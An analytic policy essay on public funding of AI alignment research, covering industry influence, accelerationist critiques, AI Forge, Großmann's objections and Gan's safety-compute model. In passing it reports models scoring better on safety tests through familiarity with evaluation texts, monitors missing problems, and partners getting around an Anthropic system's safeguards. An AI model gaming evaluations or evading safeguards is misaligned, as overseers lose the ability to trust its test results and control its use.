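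A company can shape a field's research agenda without funding it if everyone else adopts the company's definitions. In *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) read 94 papers on aligning AI with human values and found that most never define "values". Instead, the papers rely heavily on people's preferences, usually recorded as a choice between two answers. This approach suits a company that wants customers to like its chatbot. Smart and colleagues quote another critic's charge that alignment work often becomes "product development in disguise".

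They also describe how a company can benefit from the label. The European Parliament chose Anthropic's models for access to its archives because of the company's claim, which no independent body had evaluated, that its training method aligns them with human values.

The review probably overstates the companies' influence. Smart and colleagues started from four well-known papers, all written wholly or partly by company researchers, and then looked only at work that cites them, so research with other origins was less likely to be included. Half of the review's authors work for Google, so company employees can evidently criticise the industry's approach in public. But public funders still face a risk, because grant reviewers who learnt the subject from company papers may favour similar proposals even if no company asks them to.

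Public funding could shift the cost of safety work from AI companies to taxpayers. Taxpayers fund AISI's tests of commercial models, and the developers learn about flaws in their products. Drug companies, by contrast, normally pay for their clinical trials. One version of Fox's fund would go further by giving companies tax credits for alignment research, some of which they would have done anyway. It is unknown whether public money has replaced private spending. Finding out would require comparing companies' safety budgets before and after the public money arrived, and companies seldom publish those budgets.

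### Public money as a source of independence

Cutting public funding would not make researchers less dependent on AI companies. The companies run six of the ten access schemes in Lavinda's study, and a public agency runs only one. OpenAI's pledge to the biosecurity laboratory is worth almost four times the $35 million that the National Science Foundation awarded for the national research resource's new centre. That award pays for running the resource rather than for all of its computing, but the gap suggests that academics who need help will turn to the companies. Charities are an alternative and are generous at present, but they can change their priorities and have no power to demand access.

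Public money can also pay for people who know enough to challenge a company's account of its own models, as AISI's technical staff do. The critics are right about the dependence, but they would be wrong to conclude that governments should spend less. A government that funds researchers but relies on the companies for computing and model access is paying for research that only appears independent.

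Recusal, in which officials step aside from decisions that affect their private interests, is the least burdensome safeguard and works when conflicts are rare. But the chair of an agency with many AI projects would have to step aside often, and on the subjects they know best. Requiring senior officials to wait before joining a company they have funded or bought from would be simpler to enforce, but would make it harder to recruit experts.

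A compulsory levy on AI companies would replace their gifts, and the money would go into a fund they do not control. Companies would then pay part of the cost of making their products safe, and they could not threaten to withdraw their funding. The fund would still need protection from lobbying over the rate and from ministers who wanted the money for something else.

Neither measure would let a researcher see inside a model. Governments would have to require that access by law. The EU code already asks the companies that sign it to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access, and Charnock and colleagues propose using their three levels to make that word precise. British MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee have also raised the question of whether safety testing before release should be mandatory (*Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic invited to appear before Business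 Committee*, 2026).

A law written for evaluators would only partly help alignment researchers. They need months of access rather than weeks, to a version of the model that does not change, with protection from lawsuits. The law would also have to cover models that a company uses internally and never intends to sell, because a right of access that begins when the company prepares a release would miss them.

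## Is research funding the wrong response to AI risk?

Accelerationists can oppose a research grant because it might lead to regulation, while campaigners for binding rules can oppose the same grant because it might replace regulation.

### The accelerationist case

In *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023), the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen argues that AI could prevent deaths from disease, car crashes and pandemics, so slowing it down kills people. He calls such deaths "a form of murder". He lists "existential risk" alongside "sustainability" and "tech ethics" as names for a sixty-year campaign of demoralisation. His main example of the harm caution does is civilian nuclear power, which he thinks the West abandoned out of misplaced fear.

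The nuclear example is apt, but it can support the opposite conclusion. Janet Egan of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, points out that a couple of major incidents undid decades of progress in nuclear energy, and she worries that a large AI incident could do the same. Her comment appears in *Noteworthy* (2025), CNAS's annotated edition of the Trump administration's AI Action Plan. If she is right, people who want AI quickly have a strong interest in preventing accidents.

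Andreessen's argument is also about delay, and a research grant doesn't require anyone to wait. He lists basic research among the things market wealth should pay for. He cites the economist William Nordhaus's estimate that the creators of a technology capture only about 2% of its value, and takes this as proof that innovation is a kind of philanthropy. But such a small return is also the usual argument for funding research publicly.

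If people will always be the masters of technology, as he claims, most alignment research would be pointless. He makes this claim without discussing how any AI system behaves.

### What the Trump administration opposes and what it funds

The administration has mostly attacked regulation. Vice President JD Vance said in February 2025 that onerous rules would mean "paralyzing one of the most promising technologies we have seen in generations". In September 2026 several officials criticized effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and has drawn many people into AI safety. The Department of War posted "Americanism, not effective altruism", and Emil Michael, the Pentagon's head of research, called the movement's ideology "dangerous". President Trump rejected an international slowdown. *How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain*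 (Forlini, 2026) describes the campaign as an attempt to discredit anxiety about AI before it leads to legislation.

The administration takes quite a different position on research. Its July 2025 Action Plan has a section on interpretability (working out what happens inside a model), control, and robustness against deliberate attack. The plan concedes that "the inner workings of frontier AI systems are poorly understood", which makes the systems hard to trust when lives are at stake. It recommends that the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) lead a research programme and that the national research plan prioritise all three subjects.

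The plan only recommends actions, as Breaking Defense pointed out, and many of its recommendations have produced little. The Wilson Center's *America's AI Action Plan After One Year* (2026) counts seven of 103 as completed by late August 2026 and 54 as partly implemented. But the research programme does exist. In June 2026 DARPA and the National Science Foundation announced AI Forge, which will pay for university-led projects on 15 research challenges. DARPA drew these partly from a workshop with eight frontier AI companies, and it received almost 130 responses when it asked universities what they could offer (DARPA, 2026).

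The NSF announcement gives no budget, so AI Forge may be small. But the NSF justifies it with something close to the public-good argument, saying that important problems for national security remain underexplored because they have no immediate commercial use. One of the program's aims is to lay the groundwork for human control over more capable future systems, which many people would call alignment research. The administration is evidently willing to fund some of the work that supposed "doomers" want, even though it despises "doomerism".

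### A new class of overseers?

Accelerationists also object to who gains influence. The Foundation for Freedom Online's *The Emerging AI Safety Blob* (2026) describes a self-reinforcing system in which companies commission safety tests, safety groups publicise alarming results, donors subsidise journalists to cover them, and the resulting fear creates demand for more overseers. The foundation, an American group that campaigns against online censorship, expects people who once tried to police social media to end up deciding what AI systems may output.

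Its leading example is Aviv Ovadya. In 2021 he suggested alternatives to banning or restoring Donald Trump's account to Facebook's Oversight Board, including a seven-day delay on posts. Two years later OpenAI made him an adviser to a programme offering ten $100,000 grants for experiments in letting the public help set AI rules.

That money came from OpenAI, and most of the article is about evaluators, donors and proposed regulators. A public grant to a mathematician gives her no power over anyone's chatbot. A body that both funds researchers and tests models is more concerning, because the researchers it pays may help set the standards it applies. Research programmes can also be hard to close once people depend on them for a salary, especially if outsiders can't judge the work. So far public alignment funding has had the opposite problem, since the UK's Alignment Project lapsed after one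 round.

The worry about censorship has some support among researchers. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable Nor Sufficient* (Gerrit Großmann, 2026) cites an argument by Sarah Ball and Phil Hackemann that alignment methods can also serve censorship and manipulation. A technique that makes a model follow its developer's wishes works just as well for a developer who wants it to avoid a political subject. But research can also help expose such censorship. Under the Action Plan, the government should buy only models free of "top-down ideological bias", and Caleb Withers of CNAS replies that models often pick up political leanings from their training data without anyone choosing them. Distinguishing deliberate bias from these unintended leanings is partly an interpretability problem.

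### Grants in place of rules

Fox thought regulation was out of reach in 2025 because voters gave AI little attention and politicians therefore had little to gain from costly safety laws. Research was cheaper and hard to turn into a partisan fight. He expected a shock, such as an AI-enabled attack on critical infrastructure or widespread job losses, to change the political mood within about three years.

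Critics can reply that grants are easy to agree on because they require nothing of the companies, which can carry on as before while ministers say they have acted. Fox also warned that companies would use the quiet years to become too important to the economy and national security for governments to restrain. A government that only gave grants during those years would face a stronger industry when voters finally demanded rules.

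The years of little public concern about AI risk may already be over. Forlini cites a Politico poll in which 63% of Americans said AI posed at least a moderate risk of destroying humanity. Public indifference no longer explains why regulation is still difficult in Washington.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian non-profit that has worked on alignment for two decades, wants much more than regulation. Großmann quotes its 2026 statement that "the only reasonable response is to stop AI development altogether" until someone has solved the alignment problem. Voluntary research does little to reassure such campaigners. In 2023 OpenAI pledged to spend a fifth of the computing power it had then secured on aligning superintelligence over four years, but it disbanded the team responsible less than a year later.

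The institute wants to stop companies from building ever more powerful systems until alignment research succeeds, so its demand is not an argument against the research itself. Governments would probably have to spend more on alignment during a halt, since companies would have less reason to pay for it.

### Could safety research make a dangerous release likelier?

A company may hold back an AI system because it fails too often to sell, or because its executives are afraid of it. Safety research weakens both reasons, even if it adds nothing to the system's abilities. That is good if the system becomes safe enough. But a company will tend to accept more risk than it should, because it keeps the profits while most of the harm from a catastrophe would fall on other people.

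Suppose a company will release an AI system once it estimates the chance of catastrophe at below 10%, while the public would accept no more than 1%. Research that cuts the chance from 15% to 8% makes the system safer but increases the danger to the world, because the company would not otherwise have released it.

This argument is weaker if AI failures get worse gradually, because each improvement then prevents some harm and the remaining failures still serve as warnings. But if systems behave well until they become capable of something far worse, fixing the small faults would remove the warnings and leave the large danger in place.

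It also assumes that companies would otherwise wait, which they sometimes do. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026), the economist Li Gan cites an investor filing in which Anthropic says it has delayed releases so that safety measures could keep up. Better safety methods would presumably have shortened those delays. DARPA's *AI Forge* page even presents faster adoption of AI by industry and federal agencies as an expected benefit of the research.

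A binding limit on risk would answer much of this objection. If the law in the example required a risk below 1%, the company could not release the system at 8%, and further research would help it meet the limit. The objection is therefore much stronger against research without rules than against research in general.

### Großmann's three claims

Großmann, who works at the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence, doubts that alignment could ever be finished. He first argues that alignment is not well defined. If people call a system misaligned whenever it causes harm, they can explain any failure as misalignment, but only after it happens. He imagines an AI that invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2000. Its makers would have thought it aligned, but if transformers later did great damage, someone looking back could call the AI misaligned. The alternative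 is to fix a target in advance, but people disagree about values and change their minds, partly under the influence of AI.

This is a serious problem for aligning AI with "human values". It matters less for the narrower goal of making a system do what its developers and users intend, although intentions can be ambiguous too. Großmann accepts that people can specify narrow targets, such as a list of approved actions. He also finds choosing principles through a fair process more plausible than looking for one correct set of values, but someone must then decide what counts as fair.

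His second claim is that alignment is not solvable, meaning that nobody can guarantee it across open-ended conditions. No finite set of tests can certify a system for an unlimited range of inputs, and some verification problems are undecidable, so no procedure can settle every case. Training uses imperfect stand-ins for what people want, and monitors miss some problems. Even very rare failures add up. A system that fails once in a million uses would fail a thousand times a day if people used it a billion times a day.

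But these mathematical results concern the worst case. No program can check every other program for errors, yet engineers can prove that particular programs meet their specifications. ARIA hopes to do something similar with its work on formal verification. Großmann replies that any such guarantee depends on an accurate model of the world, which is hard to build for a system that deals with the public. That is a good reason to distrust a general certificate of alignment, but governments can still fund research that could make failures less frequent.

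The third claim is that alignment would not be enough, because well-behaved systems can cause harm together. In one experiment Großmann cites, groups of AI agents built from models trained to follow Anthropic's written principles met business goals more effectively than single agents, but did worse on ethics. AI could also make applications and public comments so easy to file that they overwhelm offices set up to handle only what people file themselves. Großmann admits that none of the group experiments began with agents known to be perfectly aligned, so they show only that today's safety training doesn't reliably carry over to groups.

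He concludes, more mildly than his title suggests, that alignment research remains useful but should complement political and institutional measures, and he warns that waiting for a solution could delay steps that are already needed. Some of the alternatives he favours are also research, including simulations of how AI agents compete and cooperate. The paper is a better argument against the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's call for a halt than against public funding, because a halt that lasts until someone solves alignment would be permanent if nobody can ever solve it once and for all.

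### Gan's model of safety computing

Gan's model seems to support the case for research. In his scenario, moving more of an AI company's computing power into safety work cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 51%. That is within one percentage point of the result under the best rule he tested that also slows capability research.

The model follows one company for 18 months, from an AI that can automate coding to one that outperforms the top human experts. At the start, the company gives 50% of its computing power to capability research, 5% to safety and 45% to customers. Safety work builds up a stock of knowledge, which reduces all later danger:

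danger at any moment = danger without safety knowledge × e^(−knowledge)

chance of catastrophe = 1 − e^(−total danger)

The policy cuts total danger by almost half, from 1.39 (a 75% chance) to 0.71 (a 51% chance). A regulator chooses how the company divides its computing power, but can't reduce the services customers would have received during the 18 months by more than 11.5% or delay any capability by more than a year.

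Under those limits, devoting a constant 14.8% of computing power to safety, all of it taken from customers, lowers the chance of catastrophe to 57.7%. The rest of the gain comes from timing. The best rule that takes computing power only from customers starts with more than a third of the total in safety and returns to 5% halfway through, because knowledge gained early protects against nearly all the later danger.

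Slowing capability research adds little at that budget, but much more when customers can give up more. It also matters whether customers can use the computing power that becomes free once capability research ends:

| Services customers may lose | Chance of catastrophe if customers pay for all extra safety | If research may slow and customers can use the freed computing | If research may slow and they cannot |
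|---|---|---|---|
| 11.5% | 51.0% | 51.0% | 50.1% |
| 34.5% | 36.0% | 33.9% | 28.2% |
| 69.1% | 30.0% | 21.1% | 14.5% |

The result also depends on how computing is initially divided. Anthropic's accounts for the first half of 2026 show that at least 73% of its computing spending went to uses other than serving paying customers, although those uses include serving free users and some safety work. When Gan raises the share for capability research to 65%, slowing that research can improve the result by 8.5 points rather than 0.9. He concludes from Anthropic's figures that extra computing for safety should come from capability research.

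The model can't show that safety research works, because Gan assumes it does. He took the 75% from an example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and set the productivity of safety research so that a 12-month pause at the start would cut the chance of catastrophe to 40%. He also assumes the danger ends after 18 months. If the danger continues, a constant rule with the 11.5% budget leaves the chance at 99%.

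All of this computing power comes from the company, not from public grants, and the regulator forces the company to use it for safety, so the model is as much about regulation as about research. Gan also does not test an indefinite halt. Under his assumptions, the chance of permanently losing control of AI is still 51%, which campaigners for a halt would regard as a strong reason to stop.

### Britain and the European Union

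If research funding displaced rules, governments that spent more on research would tend to regulate less. Britain appears to fit this pattern, since it has an unusually well-staffed public institute and a dedicated alignment fund but no binding law for frontier models. Labour promised in its 2024 manifesto to regulate the companies developing the most powerful models, but the promised bill had not become law by early December 2026.

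The European Union both regulates AI and funds research on it. Since August 2025, its AI Act has required developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to evaluate them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. From August 2026, the European Commission can fine developers that don't comply. The EU also funds work on trustworthy AI through Horizon Europe, its seven-year general research programme of about €95 billion, although only a small part of that could count as alignment research.

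The EU case shows that a government can both fund alignment research and regulate AI, but it leaves open whether funding affects regulation, because the EU never made alignment grants the centre of its policy. The Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, more than two years before Britain founded its institute, so their policies already differed before either government spent much on alignment. The Conservative government that created the British institute was already saying it would not rush to regulate. Later ministers also wanted to attract AI companies and stay on good terms with Washington, and either aim could explain Britain's delay in regulating.

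The United States is a third case. According to the Wilson Center, the Justice Department set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in January 2026, five months before the announcement of AI Forge. The administration didn't need a research programme as an excuse to oppose regulation. These cases offer little evidence that the grants caused the delay, though two or three countries can't show what Britain would have done without its institute.

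### What rules need from research

The best reply to those who put regulation first is that many rules depend on research. The AI Act can require a developer to evaluate its model, but someone has to invent an evaluation that works. Großmann cites an experiment in which models trained on texts about evaluation procedures refused harmful requests more often on safety tests. A regulator using those tests could mistake a model's familiarity with them for safety.

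Enforcing Gan's proposed rule would also require research. An inspector would have to tell safety work from capability work, and companies barely do this themselves. Anthropic's estimate that safety took about 6% of its research computing rests on best-effort labels for a single week. In September 2026, six AI and chip companies agreed in the White House Accord on Super Intelligence to monitor the alignment of their models and let independent auditors assess their controls. The auditors can't assess those controls well without good measures of alignment.

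Technical findings can lead to binding action quickly. The Wilson Center reports that in June 2026 the Trump administration temporarily restricted foreign access to an Anthropic system after the company's partners found ways around its safeguards. Findings can also go unused. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation has published evaluations of several Chinese models, one of them with AISI, but there is no public record of how agencies use these evaluations.

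Governments should not postpone every rule until alignment research advances. They can now protect employees who raise concerns, make developers liable for harm and require companies to report serious incidents. The AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than a set amount of computation, which officials can check without knowing whether the model is aligned. Research matters most for rules that require a company to show that its system is safe, because nobody yet knows what would count as adequate proof.
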